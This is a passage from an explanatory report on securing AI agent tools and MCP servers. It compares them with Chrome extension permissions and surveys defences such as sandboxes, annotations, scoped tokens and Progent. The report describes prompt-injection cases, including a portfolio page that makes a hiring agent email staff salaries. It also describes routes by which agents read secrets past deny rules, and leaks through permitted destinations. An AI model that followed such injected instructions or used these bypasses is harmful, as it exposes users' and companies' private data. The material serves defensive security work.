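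A developer submits an extension to the Chrome Web Store, which reviews it before publication. Chrome warns the user about the more intrusive permissions during installation. Later versions install automatically.

Chrome also has a better way of identifying extensions than the labels many agent hosts use for servers. As Boodman (2010) explains in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions*, an extension's ID is a public key, and the developer signs the extension with the matching private key. Someone who copies the code therefore cannot copy the ID.

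### The case for limited permissions

*Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Saxena and Boodman, 2010) made the argument behind this design. At the time, Firefox extensions ran with all of the user's privileges, so they could change any file and start other programs. Their developers usually meant well but were often not security experts. If a hostile website exploited a mistake in an extension, the attacker could do everything the extension could.

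Barth and colleagues analysed 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 22 (88%) needed less than full privileges. They proposed giving each extension only the access it needs, splitting it into parts with different privileges, and isolating those parts from each other and from websites. Google adopted the design for Chrome.

The argument assumes an honest developer who makes mistakes. A dishonest one can simply declare the permissions that an attack requires.

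In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) tested the architecture on the 50 most popular Chrome extensions and 50 chosen at random. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of the 100 extensions and built attacks to confirm them. They did not study malicious extensions, because stopping those requires other methods, such as store scans and user warnings.

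In 27 extensions, an attacker could take over the core, the part that holds the permissions. Without a permission system, each takeover would have exposed everything the browser can do. Permissions substantially reduced the damage in 15 of the 27, four of which exposed nothing. They helped much less in the other 12, where the developer had requested access to all sites and a takeover therefore exposed every website.

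Carlini and colleagues did not measure how many of those requests were unnecessary. A survey in *Verified Security for Browser Extensions* (Livshits, Guha and Fredrikson, 2010) found that many extensions had more privileges than they needed. Carlini and colleagues expected careless developers to request too many permissions, but the 27 vulnerable extensions requested permissions slightly less often than the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant.

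Developers also neglected easy defences. In 31 extensions, at least one flaw arose because developers did not use encrypted connections where available or did not insert outside text into a page as plain text. Chrome required developers to separate an extension's core from the scripts that handle web pages, but 23 of 61 extensions (38%) were written so that an attacker who took over the page scripts could have used some or all of the core's permissions.

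Carlini and colleagues found that two bans on unsafe ways of loading scripts would have prevented 47 of the 50 core vulnerabilities without permanently breaking any of the 100 extensions. They concluded that the browser should make such defences compulsory. Google introduced similar bans from Chrome 18, partly because of the study. But *Extending a Hand to Attackers* later reported 59 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions and attributed them to security requirements that developers still find difficult to meet.

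When Carlini and colleagues later checked the repairs, they found that several developers had introduced new vulnerabilities. Even when developers were honest, a review of one version was poor evidence about the next.

### When an update needs new consent

According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, if an extension update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission.

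Not every new permission has this effect. Lobanov (2025) asked in *Extension new permissions*, a thread on Google's developer forum, whether users would always see a prompt. Oliver Dunk of the Chrome team replied that Chrome combines some permissions and does not ask again if the user has already agreed to something broader. For version 1.5 of Recipe Saver, the rule would work as follows:

| Change in version 1.5 | What Chrome does |
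|---|---|
| It requests access to the user's bookmarks | Disables the extension until the user accepts |
| It requests `tabs`, which reveals browsing activity | Installs the update, because access to all websites already covers that warning |
| It sends the text of every page to the developer | Installs the update, because the permissions are the same |
| A new owner publishes it with the same permissions | Installs the update, because the permissions are the same |

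The rule can cause problems for developers. In *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update*, Idrees (2025) complained that a small bug fix had disabled an extension for its users, and said the update requested no new permissions. Idrees had overlooked a change that triggered the rule. Dunk pointed out that the release had added access to `http://localhost:3000`, an address on the user's own computer.

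Developers may lose users when an update prompts for new permissions, so they have a reason to request broad access at the start. Attackers can do the same. DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* (2026) describes a fake version of Google's Authenticator that requested broad, unnecessary permissions and contained dormant components. Its developer could have delivered a malicious update without asking users for more permissions.

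### Cyberhaven and ShadyPanda

In December 2024, an attacker published a malicious version of an extension from Cyberhaven, a data security company. Cyberhaven (2024) traced the attack to a fraudulent email sent on 24 December. An employee followed a link in the email to a genuine Google page and authorised an application that could publish to the company's store account. The employee had multi-factor authentication enabled, but Google did not prompt for it at that step.

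The attacker added code to a clean copy of the extension, and the Chrome Web Store approved the new version after its usual review. That version reached some of Cyberhaven's customers and collected Facebook access credentials, apparently to reach advertising accounts. Cyberhaven detected it at 11:54 pm UTC on 25 December and removed it within an hour. An outside investigation, summarised in Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025), identified more than 30 other extensions that the same campaign might have compromised, with over 2.6 million users in total.

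Cyberhaven did not say in either analysis whether the malicious version declared new permissions, so the case is better evidence about store review, which failed, than about Chrome's consent rule.

ShadyPanda, a campaign that Koi reported in December 2025, included five browser extensions that had worked legitimately for years. One was called Clean Master, and some had earned Google's "Featured" and "Verified" labels. In mid-2024, after the five had gained more than 300,000 installations, their publisher released an update that recorded users' browsing, and Chrome and Edge installed it automatically. The update also fetched new instructions from a server every hour, so the publisher could change what the extensions did without another release.

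Most of the 4.3 million infected users in Koi's total come from another operation, five Edge extensions with 4 million installations. Koi describes only two of the five as comprehensive spyware, but one of them, WeTab, has 3 million installations. These extensions already had access to all websites and cookies, so a more harmful update would not have needed further consent.

The extension store reviewed and approved the malicious update to Cyberhaven's extension, so reviewing every update is not enough if the reviewer misses the harmful code. Koi, which sells software that monitors extensions after installation, is therefore only partly right to blame stores for reviewing submissions and then ignoring what happens afterwards.

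### Extensions that change owners

An attacker can also buy an extension that people already use. QuickLens, which let users search their screen with Google Lens, was up for sale within two days of its publication in October 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). Its owner changed on 1 February 2026, and a malicious update followed on 17 February. The extension kept working as before, so its roughly 7,000 users had little reason to notice.

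Chofield explains in *Chrome extensions turned malicious after ownership transfer* that the harmful code came from an outside server while the extension was running. A reviewer who read the submitted files would have found only a small function that appeared to create images. The trade publication SC Media reports that the update requested new permissions. If any of them triggered a new warning, Chrome would have disabled the extension until the user accepted the permissions, but the user would still not have learned about the new owner.

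QuickLens was part of a larger campaign. Zanki (2026), in *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*, identified 19 extensions that could steal passwords and cryptocurrency. The attacker created 14 of them and bought the other five, including QuickLens, according to The Hacker News' *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Found With Wallet-Stealing and Crypto-Draining Code* (2026). Smith, in *Superior*, reports that one of the purchased extensions had about 70,000 users on Chrome and 10,000 on Edge. The update could have reached these users, but they are not confirmed victims.

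A public key does not reveal whether an extension has a new owner, because the extension keeps its ID when someone sells it. The ID shows only that an update belongs to the same extension.

### How far the comparison with agent tools holds

Experience with extensions is useful for agents only where the two work in similar ways:

| Premise | Chrome extensions | Agent tools |
|---|---|---|
| Software changes without a new decision by the user | Updates install automatically | Some hosts update plugins automatically, and operators can change remote servers at any time |
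| Users grant broad access in advance | An extension may have access to every website | A single rule may allow every tool on a server |
| A store checks the software | The Chrome Web Store reviews submissions | Some marketplaces scan skills, but the official MCP registry does not examine code |
| The platform enforces declared limits | Chrome refuses access that the manifest does not list | The host controls which calls it sends, but not what a remote server does with them |
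| The developer decides how the software uses its access | The extension's code determines this | The model chooses and combines tools during each task |

Browser extensions are a good comparison for automatic updates, broad permission grants and store review, though agents are often worse off. A local server that runs with all of the user's privileges is more like a 2010 Firefox extension than a Chrome extension. Store review is unreliable even for browsers, which have had years to improve it. In October 2026, Socket's researchers found 319 Chrome extensions that redirected searches and had 13.4 million downloads in total, according to Tom's Guide's *Over 300 Chrome extensions found hijacking searches of 13.4 million users*.

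The comparison is weaker for enforcement, because a host cannot see what a remote server does with a call. A calendar server that declares read-only access could still delete old entries whenever the host calls its `list_events` tool. A permission manifest would not prevent this unless something outside the server enforced it. The calendar service could do so by giving the server a read-only credential. For a local server, the host could enforce the manifest itself with a sandbox, much as Chrome enforces permissions for extensions.

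This difference matters less when the danger is misuse of data. Chrome can stop an extension from reading a page, but if it lets the extension read the page and contact its developer's server, it cannot control what the developer does with the text. In that respect, the developer is as hard to supervise as the operator of a remote server.

Agents also differ because a model decides how to combine their tools. An administrator might have good reasons to approve one tool that reads customer notes and another that posts to a public forum. The model could then post a customer's note to the forum, which neither tool's developer planned for and neither definition describes. A reviewer can at least check an extension's code to see where the data goes, unless the extension fetches more code later, as QuickLens did.

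*CrossFire* (2016) showed that a malicious Firefox extension could use the abilities of legitimate ones, because Firefox did not isolate extensions from each other. The malicious extension needed no suspicious function calls of its own, which made it hard to detect. Stronger isolation suits browsers, where most extensions work independently, but it is more disruptive for agents, because users want them to pass information from one tool to another.

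### Remedies that carry over

Narrow access is probably the most useful browser remedy, because it limits the harm from a bad update even if nobody detects it. Google encourages developers to request optional permissions only when a feature needs them. It also offers `activeTab`, which gives an extension temporary access to the user's current site without a permission warning. An agent's host could similarly let a tool read only the document a user selects for a task. The selection would serve as consent, so this need not add to approval fatigue.

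A host could also adapt Chrome's rule on new permissions by asking for new consent when a server adds a tool, adds an argument or requests a more powerful credential. This would interrupt users less than asking whenever the hash of a tool definition changes, but it would miss a poisoned tool description if the server requested no new access.

A registry could record each change of ownership, and hosts could hold back further updates until someone approves the new owner. QuickLens's malicious update came 16 days after the transfer. These measures would not help if a seller quietly handed over the account's password, or if an attacker took over the account, as at Cyberhaven.

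After the attack, Cyberhaven required its security team to approve applications that request access to company accounts, and removed employees' permanent access to the store. It also began notifying its security staff and engineers of every release. Publishers of MCP servers and skills could adopt all these measures. Cyberhaven also planned to let customers control when they receive updates. A three-day delay would have kept out Cyberhaven's malicious version, which was gone by the early hours of 26 December, but would not have stopped ShadyPanda's update, which went unreported for more than a year.

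Removing software from a store does not remove it from users' computers. In July 2026, Google and Microsoft withdrew ModHeader, an extension with more than 1.6 million downloads, after researchers found hidden code for collecting the addresses of visited sites. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) explains that the collection was off by default, but people who had already installed the extension remained at risk. An organisation that uses agents therefore needs a list of the servers, plugins and skills on each machine, with their versions, and a way to disable them centrally.

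## Rules about tools and rules about effects

An administrator with a complete list of an agent's tools still has to work out what the agent can do with them. Most rules name a tool, but the people who write them usually want to prevent an effect, such as reading a password file or sending data out of the company. Banning one tool prevents the effect only if no other tool can produce it, and any new server may add a tool that can.

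### A secrets file with a second reader

Suppose a software project has a `.env` file that holds the password to the company's database. A developer gives Claude Code the deny rule `Read(./.env)`, which stops the agent's built-in reader from opening the file. The developer later registers a local server called `files` and allows all of its tools. One of them, `read_file`, can open any file in the project, including `.env`.

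The new tool's qualified name is `mcp__files__read_file`. The deny rule doesn't match it, so the agent can read the password without a prompt. Anthropic documents which routes to a file its `Read` rules cover, and rules for MCP tools in a settings file match only names:

| How the agent reaches `.env` | Does the deny rule apply? |
|---|---|
| The built-in reader | Yes |
| The built-in search tools | Yes, on a best-effort basis |
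| A link elsewhere in the project that leads to the file | Yes, for the built-in tools |
| A shell command that Claude Code recognises as reading a named file | Yes |
| A shell search of the whole folder that does not name the file | No |
| A script that opens the file itself | No |
| `read_file` on the `files` server | No |

Users have run into these limits. *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets*, by jankovd, describes a project whose settings denied reads of a secrets folder. A line from a file in that folder still appeared in the agent's output. The line was formatted like a text search result, so the agent probably reached the file through a search rather than the file-reading tool.

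eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) argues that Claude Code needs stronger protection for sensitive files. It cites a public request from July 2025 for a `.claudeignore` file, in which users would list files that the agent must not see. Anthropic's documentation now warns that such a file has no effect and tells users to move its entries into deny rules. Anyone who created the file on the assumption that it worked had no protection from it.

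Other public reports describe rules that should have applied but did not. theorydelta, an online field guide to agent software, lists one report that Claude Code 2.1.49 silently ignored deny rules for particular paths, and another that deny rules did not apply to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a task. Fixing such bugs would not close the `read_file` gap, because there the rule works as documented.

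Extending a file rule to more shell commands can also cause needless approval prompts. Aident AI's *Claude Code Keeps Prompting for Read(.env)?* discusses two public reports about version 2.1.259. In one, a user with a `Read(.env)` denial had to approve searches limited to TypeScript files, which could not have opened `.env`. The host has to predict from a command's text which files the command will open. If it predicts too cautiously, users may delete the rule to stop the prompts, which Aident AI advises against.

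### Text rules and the programs behind them

A rule about a shell command matches the text the model writes. The same program can start in several ways, and one program can start another, so the text doesn't reliably show what will run. Anthropic states that a deny or ask rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It also says that rules that try to restrict a command's arguments are fragile. For example, a rule may limit a download program to one website, but the site can redirect the request elsewhere.

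Such rules are still useful against ordinary mistakes, since an agent that misjudges a task will probably write the command in its usual form. They are much weaker when the agent is following an injected instruction, because the attacker can choose a different form of the command.

A sandbox restricts the effect more directly. The operating system checks each attempt to open a file, and according to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing*, the restriction holds whatever the command tries to do. But Claude Code's sandbox does not apply to the built-in reader, so the developer needs both the sandbox and the `Read` rule. On Windows, the sandbox is available only through Microsoft's Linux subsystem.

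A sandbox around an agent also doesn't necessarily contain its servers. In Docker's sandbox product, local servers run on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox. A server like `files` could therefore read a file that the agent's own commands cannot open. The developer could run the server under an account without access to `.env`, or keep the password off the machine. Either measure would also work against other servers that can read files, whatever their tools are called.

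### What the four annotations mean

Instead of naming tools, a rule can refer to what they do. The Model Context Protocol has let servers declare this in annotations since March 2025. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) explains the four that describe behaviour:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
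| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | A client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool interacts with outside systems or people | True |

If a server declares nothing about a tool, a client should by default treat the tool as able to write, destroy data and reach the outside world, and should not assume that repeating a call is safe.

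When developers first discussed the proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The specification calls the annotations hints and, beyond its warning about untrusted servers, lets each client decide how much weight to give them. The documentation for the official C# software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is closer to Hosmer's position, advising clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

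Many servers leave annotations out. PolicyLayer's *The State of MCP Security* (2026) classified 25,329 tools on 1,787 servers and reported that 96.8% of them do not warn the agent about destructive behaviour. That figure seems to be a share of all tools, including those with nothing to warn about, so it doesn't show how many destructive tools lack a warning. PolicyLayer also sells products for controlling agents. Still, a client that treated a missing warning as a sign of safety would often be wrong.

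Some clients follow the cautious defaults. *MCP tool annotations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's developer mode labels a tool "WRITE" if it has no annotation. Copilot in VS Code asks for confirmation before it runs any tool not marked read-only. It runs tools marked read-only without a prompt, which relies on the server's labels being true.

### A rule that allows every read-only tool

Google lets Gemini CLI users write rules that match annotations. The following rule allows every MCP tool that declares itself read-only:

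```toml
[[rule]]
toolName = "*"
mcpName = "*"
toolAnnotations = { readOnlyHint = true }
decision = "allow"
priority = 100
```

Because `mcpName` is a wildcard, the rule accepts declarations from every server, including servers that nobody has registered yet. Four invented cases show what follows:

| Tool | Declaration | What the tool does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_manuals` | Read-only | Searches the company's manuals | Runs without a prompt |
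| `read_file` | Read-only | Reads any project file, including `.env` | Runs without a prompt |
| `check_disk` | Read-only | Deletes files | Runs without a prompt |
| `export_records` | None | Sends customer records to a partner | The rule does not match, so another rule or the default decides |

The server behind `check_disk` makes a deliberately false declaration, which the host cannot detect from the tool's definition. The `read_file` declaration is true. A public issue titled *Request: Add missing tool annotations* records that the official filesystem server marks `read_file` as read-only, and praises the server for annotating all 14 of its tools. The read-only annotation describes whether a tool changes anything, so it can be accurate for a tool that reveals a password. It can also be accurate for a tool that fetches web pages, although every request sends an outside computer text that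 the model chose.

Naming one server in `mcpName` makes the rule much safer. If an administrator replaces the wildcard with `docs`, a server the company runs itself, the rule relies only on the company's own declarations. Similarly, the read-only mode of GitHub's server offers only the tools GitHub has marked read-only, and about 17% of users turn it on, according to Model Context Protocol.

The argument for denying by default also applies to tools that declare nothing. If a host treats a harmless search tool as able to write, the user sees an extra prompt, but if it treats a tool that deletes records as read-only, the company may lose the records.

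Whoever writes a rule also has to know whether the host fills in missing values. Docker sets `readOnly` to false for tools that don't declare it, so a policy that requires approval whenever `readOnly` is false includes them. According to Google's documentation, Gemini CLI matches only annotations present in the definition, so a rule that denies tools with `readOnlyHint = false` would miss every tool that declares nothing, including `export_records`. In Gemini CLI, it is safer to allow read-only tools from trusted servers and use a lower-priority rule to require user approval for everything else.

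### Three tools that form a path

Even accurate rules for individual tools can miss a danger that comes from using the tools together. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, read text from untrusted sources and send information out. Someone who controls some of the untrusted text can try to make the agent collect the private data and send it out.

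Consider an agent that helps a company hire staff. An administrator approves three tools, each for a good reason:

| Tool | Reason for approval | What it adds to the path |
|---|---|---|
| `get_salaries` | The agent needs pay levels to draft offers | Private data |
| `open_page` | Applicants link to examples of their work | Outside text |
| `send_email` | The agent replies to applicants | A way to send data out |

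An applicant could hide an instruction in a portfolio page to send them the salaries of current staff. If the agent opens the page and the model follows the instruction, the agent looks up the salaries and emails them to the applicant. The host finds an allow rule for every call, so coverage is 100%. Restricting `send_email` to known addresses would not help, because the agent is supposed to be able to email the applicant.

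Nobody approved this path, and reviewing every combination quickly becomes impractical. For n tools, the number of pairs is

n × (n − 1) / 2

| Tools | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |

In the earlier example, a server update took an agent from 40 tools to 50. An administrator who reviews tools one at a time has ten more to review, but one who reviews pairs has 445 more pairs. Most pairs are harmless. The count doesn't include differences in the order of calls or in their arguments.

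The administrator could reduce the work by labeling each tool according to whether it reads private data, whether it takes in outside text, and whether it can send data out. Fifty tools would need 150 labels, and the ten new tools would need 30. One rule could then require approval before an agent sends anything out in a session that has used both a tool that reads private data and a tool that takes in outside text. Invariant Labs' *Toxic flow analysis* similarly uses such properties to build a graph of possible tool sequences and score the dangerous ones.

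The current annotations cannot supply these labels, because none of them marks private data and `openWorldHint` does not distinguish a tool that only reads outside text from one that can also send messages. In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including one on trust and sensitivity from GitHub and OpenAI. The working group on annotations is also considering attaching them to a tool's results, according to Model Context Protocol's list of open questions. That would help with a tool such as `search_email`, which might return a colleague's note in one call and a stranger's message in the next.

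New labels would have the same trust problem as the old ones if they came from the servers. Administrators could write the labels instead, but someone would have to keep them up to date. Many useful agents also need all three abilities. An email assistant reads private messages, receives text from strangers and writes replies, so a ban on the combination would rule it out. Information-flow systems, which track where data came from, try to make finer distinctions.

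Users combine servers freely, so the danger depends on the whole session. Researchers have demonstrated an attack that began with the description of a Google Calendar event, which the agent read through a calendar server before using a separate tool to run code. Golan Yosef of the security company Pynt examined more than 280 servers for two of the relevant properties, untrusted input and powerful actions. *MCP Poses Security Risks* reports his finding that the risk rises rapidly as users add servers.

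PolicyLayer puts a number on part of this. It found that 40% of servers offer a tool that destroys data or runs commands, and gives a 92% chance that a set of five servers includes at least one such tool. The second figure follows from the first if users choose servers independently and at random:

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

People choose servers for a purpose, so the share for real sets of five could be higher or lower. The calculation also counts only single dangerous tools, not paths from one tool to another.

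### The survey of 1,384 tools

An October 2026 survey, published on the programming site dev.to by a developer writing as dishant_desle, searched source code for such paths. It used an open-source scanner called AgentSploit to examine 1,384 tools on 28 MCP servers written in Python, as their code stood on 20 October. Blanco (2026) reports the survey's methods and results in *1.384 herramientas MCP analizadas*.

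The survey sorted tools into sources, which bring in outside content, and sinks, which take actions with real consequences:

| Category | Tools | Share of all tools |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 239 | 17.3% |
| Sinks | 384 | 27.7% |
| Both at once | 59 | 4.3% |

Fourteen of the 28 servers offered both a source and a sink, so an agent connected to any one of those fourteen could read outside content and act on it without a second server.

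The categories depend largely on the names of tools and their arguments. A tool counts as a source if its name contains a word such as "fetch" or "search", or if it takes an argument such as `url` or `path`. It counts as a sink if its name contains a word such as "send" or "delete", or if it takes an argument such as `command` or `query`. So a tool called `search_manuals` with a `query` argument counts as both, even if it only searches the company's manuals. The 59 probably include some tools like this.

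Other features of the survey make its count too low. The scanner found no tools on three servers because they register tools through their own frameworks, which it did not read. The survey also counted only combinations within a single server, so its count of 14 leaves out paths that an agent creates by combining a source from one server with a sink from another. The survey counts both private files and strangers' web pages as sources, so its results cannot show how many servers meet all three of Willison's conditions.

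The scanner also flagged nine tool descriptions from AWS, Google, Home Assistant and arXiv servers as suspicious. The survey classed all nine as harmless after a manual review. Several were firm instructions to call one tool before another. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner raised similar false alarms.

### Calls from code that the agent writes

An agent can also combine tools by writing a program that calls them, as in Docker's code mode, described earlier. If the host receives only the call to the program, it can't apply its rules for the individual tools. The check then has to happen where the program's calls pass through, which in Docker's case is the gateway.

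Docker's policies can permit a tool, permit it only with approval, or forbid it. When a call needs approval, the gateway sends a question to the client that made the request. A program running in code mode has no way to pass that question on, so the gateway denies the call:

| Policy for the tool | The agent calls it directly | A program in code mode calls it |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | The call runs | The call runs |
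| Permit with approval | The gateway asks for confirmation | The gateway denies the call |
| Forbid, or no matching permit | The gateway denies the call | The gateway denies the call |

This is the safer way to handle an approval request that nobody can answer, because an agent cannot avoid approval by putting the call in a program. But it makes some programs fail partway. Suppose a program creates a summary ticket and then closes 20 old ones, and only closing needs approval. The summary would exist, but the 20 old tickets would stay open. A frustrated administrator might then permit closing without approval, which would also remove the prompt for direct calls.

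Approvals of direct calls have limits too. Docker's prompt names the server or gateway tool and gives the policy's reason, but it leaves out the arguments, so the user cannot see which ticket the agent is trying to close. Every matching request needs a new confirmation. After the user agrees, the gateway evaluates the request again and checks that the answer belongs to that request. But an unattended client can answer the prompt itself, so Docker advises administrators to forbid anything that must never happen.

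Checking each call separately does not prevent harmful combinations of calls. If the policy permits both a salary lookup tool and an email tool, the gateway would let a program look up salaries and email them. The data could also pass from one tool to the other inside the program without entering the model's context, so a monitor that reads only the model's messages might miss it.

Code that does not use tools is even harder to govern. A script that the agent writes and runs through the shell can open `.env` or contact a website without making a tool call that the host or a gateway could check. Model Context Protocol recommends network controls or sandboxing wherever an organisation needs to guarantee that data cannot leave. Protecting the developer's password requires blocking the script's process from opening the file or from connecting to any address outside an approved list.

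## Ways to keep a policy complete as tools are added

An administrator cannot name the tools that servers will add next month, so any list of tool names soon becomes incomplete. A policy could still cover those tools if its rules referred to their effects instead of their names, as an operating system's limits on opening files do.

### Can today's rules cover tomorrow's tools?

The argument that they can has four steps:

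1. Every effect that an agent can produce passes through an enforcer, a mechanism that can refuse it.
2. The effects belong to a few fixed kinds, and a new tool does not add another kind.
3. The policy has a decision for each kind.
4. The policy therefore has a decision for every effect of every tool, whoever wrote the tool and whenever it arrived.

Short lists of effects exist. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, defines a tool call as a request that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit, transform, retrieve or act on information. This list probably covers every tool, but its categories are too broad for useful rules. A single decision about "writing" would apply equally to a calendar entry and a bank transfer. An operating system can distinguish narrower categories, such as opening a file or connecting to an address, but it cannot distinguish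 a connection that carries a search query from one that carries an order to delete a customer's record.

Step 1 fails for remote servers because requests are processed on the operator's computers. An enforcer on the agent's side can block a request or limit what it contains, but it can't control what the server does with it. As with the `check_account` tool described earlier, the host receives only the answer.

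An administrator might instead read each new tool's code and record its effects once, but Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever do a particular thing, such as send a file. A program could send the file only after a calculation ends, and there is no general way to tell whether a calculation ends. This limits code review and scanning more than enforcement, because an operating system can block the transfer when the program attempts it, without having predicted it.

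Some harms also depend on what the data means. A user might ask an agent to pay the bill described in a document. If an attacker has changed the account number in that document, the agent does what the user asked and pays the attacker. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that four independently built defences left mostly the same cases unsolved, including payments whose details come from a document. It treats these cases as a limit shared by every defence that tracks how data moves.

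A policy can therefore be complete only in the sense that an enforcer that checks every effect can apply a decision someone has made for that kind of effect. That decision may still be wrong in a particular case, and effects on other people's machines need a different limit.

### Holding new tools until someone reviews them

The most cautious way to handle an unknown tool is to withhold it until a person has reviewed it. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, separates whether the model can see and call a tool at all from whether a particular call may run. A host that withholds new tools should hide them from the model as well as block calls to them, because a poisoned description can mislead a model that reads it.

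Requiring a reviewer to approve each new tool before agents can use it leaves no gap in the policy, but the reviews take time, and agents have to wait for the tool. The reviewer also cannot foresee everything the code will do.

Software could do part of the review. *ToolGuardian* (2026) applies written rules to facts about each tool. Its test covered 16 tools and 20 scenarios, too few to reliably estimate how often it would wrongly approve or refuse a tool.

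### AgentBound and permission manifests

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) bases access decisions on the resources that a server can reach rather than on individual tools. Each server comes with a manifest, much like a Chrome extension's, that lists capabilities from a fixed set of fewer than 20, including reading files, running commands and connecting to the network. The user then narrows each capability, for example to one folder or one web address. The server runs in a container, an isolated environment that starts with no access and receives only what the manifest and the user both allow.

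If an approved server adds a tool, the tool runs without a new decision, but only with the access that the server already has. A tool that needs to read files will fail if the manifest lists only network access.

Few servers have such a manifest, so the researchers had language models write them from the source code of 296 popular servers. They sent 96 of the results to the servers' developers, and about three quarters did not reply. Roughly 17 developers accepted the manifest and four rejected it, which gives the paper's headline accuracy:

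17 / (17 + 4) ≈ 81%

That is weak evidence, because developers who answer may differ from those who don't. The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the models' versions agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 decisions (96%). In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the models left out a capability that the researchers included. Such an omission makes a server fail, which somebody will probably notice.

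The containers stopped nine attacks, including one by a map server that switched to an attacker's address. They did not stop an attack in which a time server's description redirected cryptocurrency transfers made with another tool, or one that used a flaw to alter database queries. Neither attack needed more access than the policy allowed.

Starting a server took a few tenths of a second longer in a container, and each later operation took less than a millisecond longer on average. The prompts are a bigger drawback than the delay, because users approve each folder and address, and must do so again on every run if the folders and addresses keep changing. This could lead to the approval fatigue described earlier.

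A manifest is also weak evidence of a server's intent. Of the 296 servers, 83% needed network access and 74% needed to read files, so a malicious server that requests both looks ordinary. AgentBound installs a server's package before it applies the network limits, so harmful code that runs during installation, as Shai-Hulud's did, could contact an outside address.

### Sandboxes and leaks through permitted addresses

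A sandbox that limits network addresses can still let data leak through the permitted ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows outgoing email, where an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the same weakness in a tool's own code. The paper's tool extracted text from documents using an outside service that the policy allowed. It kept a salary sheet from one call and hid it in the next request, which was supposed to contain only an invoice. The publisher's signature was valid throughout.

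MCPGuard-Dynamic is Meta's software for restricting the files and addresses that a tool can reach. In tests on one tool, it blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in every trial when its operating-system controls were on. It let the tool's hidden transfer through in every trial, in all seven configurations. Across 91 attack variants, a list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 that used an attacker's address but none of the 20 that used a permitted one.

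Aun and colleagues propose limiting the data that each running copy of the program receives. Their system keeps one copy that never holds user data. For each call, it makes temporary copies, gives each one only the data that its destination may see, and discards them afterwards. The copy that contacts the text service would receive the invoice but not the salary sheet, so hidden code in that copy could not leak the salary sheet.

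The approach had no detected leaks in 153 attack runs, while the tested alternatives leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. A call that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which was 2 to 28 times faster than restarting the tool for each call.

Of the designs considered here, this one comes closest to the four-step argument, because its rules apply to data and destinations regardless of the tool. An unknown tool can send a destination only what the organisation has cleared that destination to receive. But someone has to label the data and decide those clearances. The guarantee also depends on the copies being properly isolated, and it does not cover harmful commands sent to a permitted service.

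### Credentials that limit a remote server

An organisation can't sandbox another company's computers, but it can limit the credentials it gives them. Gaire and colleagues recommend giving each tool a token that works only for that tool's purpose and carries specific rights, such as read-only access. They also recommend short-lived credentials, so that a stolen one is useful only briefly.

Scoped tokens let the service that holds the data enforce the policy. If a remote server has a token that only allows reading invoices, the accounting service will refuse its request to change a supplier's bank details, whether the request came from a poisoned tool description, a new tool or a dishonest operator. A tool that the server adds later gets no further access to the accounting service unless someone issues a token with broader permissions.

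The operator can still keep every invoice it reads with the token. The token also can't be narrower than the rights the service offers. Yan sorted 120 tools by the broad read, write and admin levels common in such tokens, then translated each level into the actions it implies. Those actions matched people's full description of the tool's actions in only 16.7% of cases. An administrator may therefore have to grant "write" access to a server that only needs to add comments. The case for narrow credentials rests more on this reasoning than on measured attack rates, but few other measures still work after a request has left the organisation.

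### Progent's rules for tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule language that covers a call's arguments as well as its tool. A rule might allow `send_payment` only when the recipient is Acme and the amount is below 1,000. Progent checks prohibitions before permissions and blocks any call that no rule matches.

No administrator could write such rules for every task, so a language model writes them from the user's request and the list of tools. It can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic, then compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies the new policy P′ automatically only when

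A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. For an agent paying an invoice, the steps might be:

| Proposed change | Comparison | What Progent does |
|---|---|---|
| Allow payments to Acme | Adds calls | Requires approval |
| Limit those payments to 900, the amount on the invoice | Removes calls | Applies the change |
| Also allow payments to an account named in an email | Adds calls | Requires approval |

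On AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, 6% of policy changes needed approval. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Every expansion was accepted automatically in these experiments, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

Progent has no rule for a tool that arrives during a task, so it blocks the tool until someone approves an expansion of the policy. If the tool is already on the list when the task starts, the model judges it by its name and description. In a second test, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded involved harmful tools that closely resembled legitimate ones.

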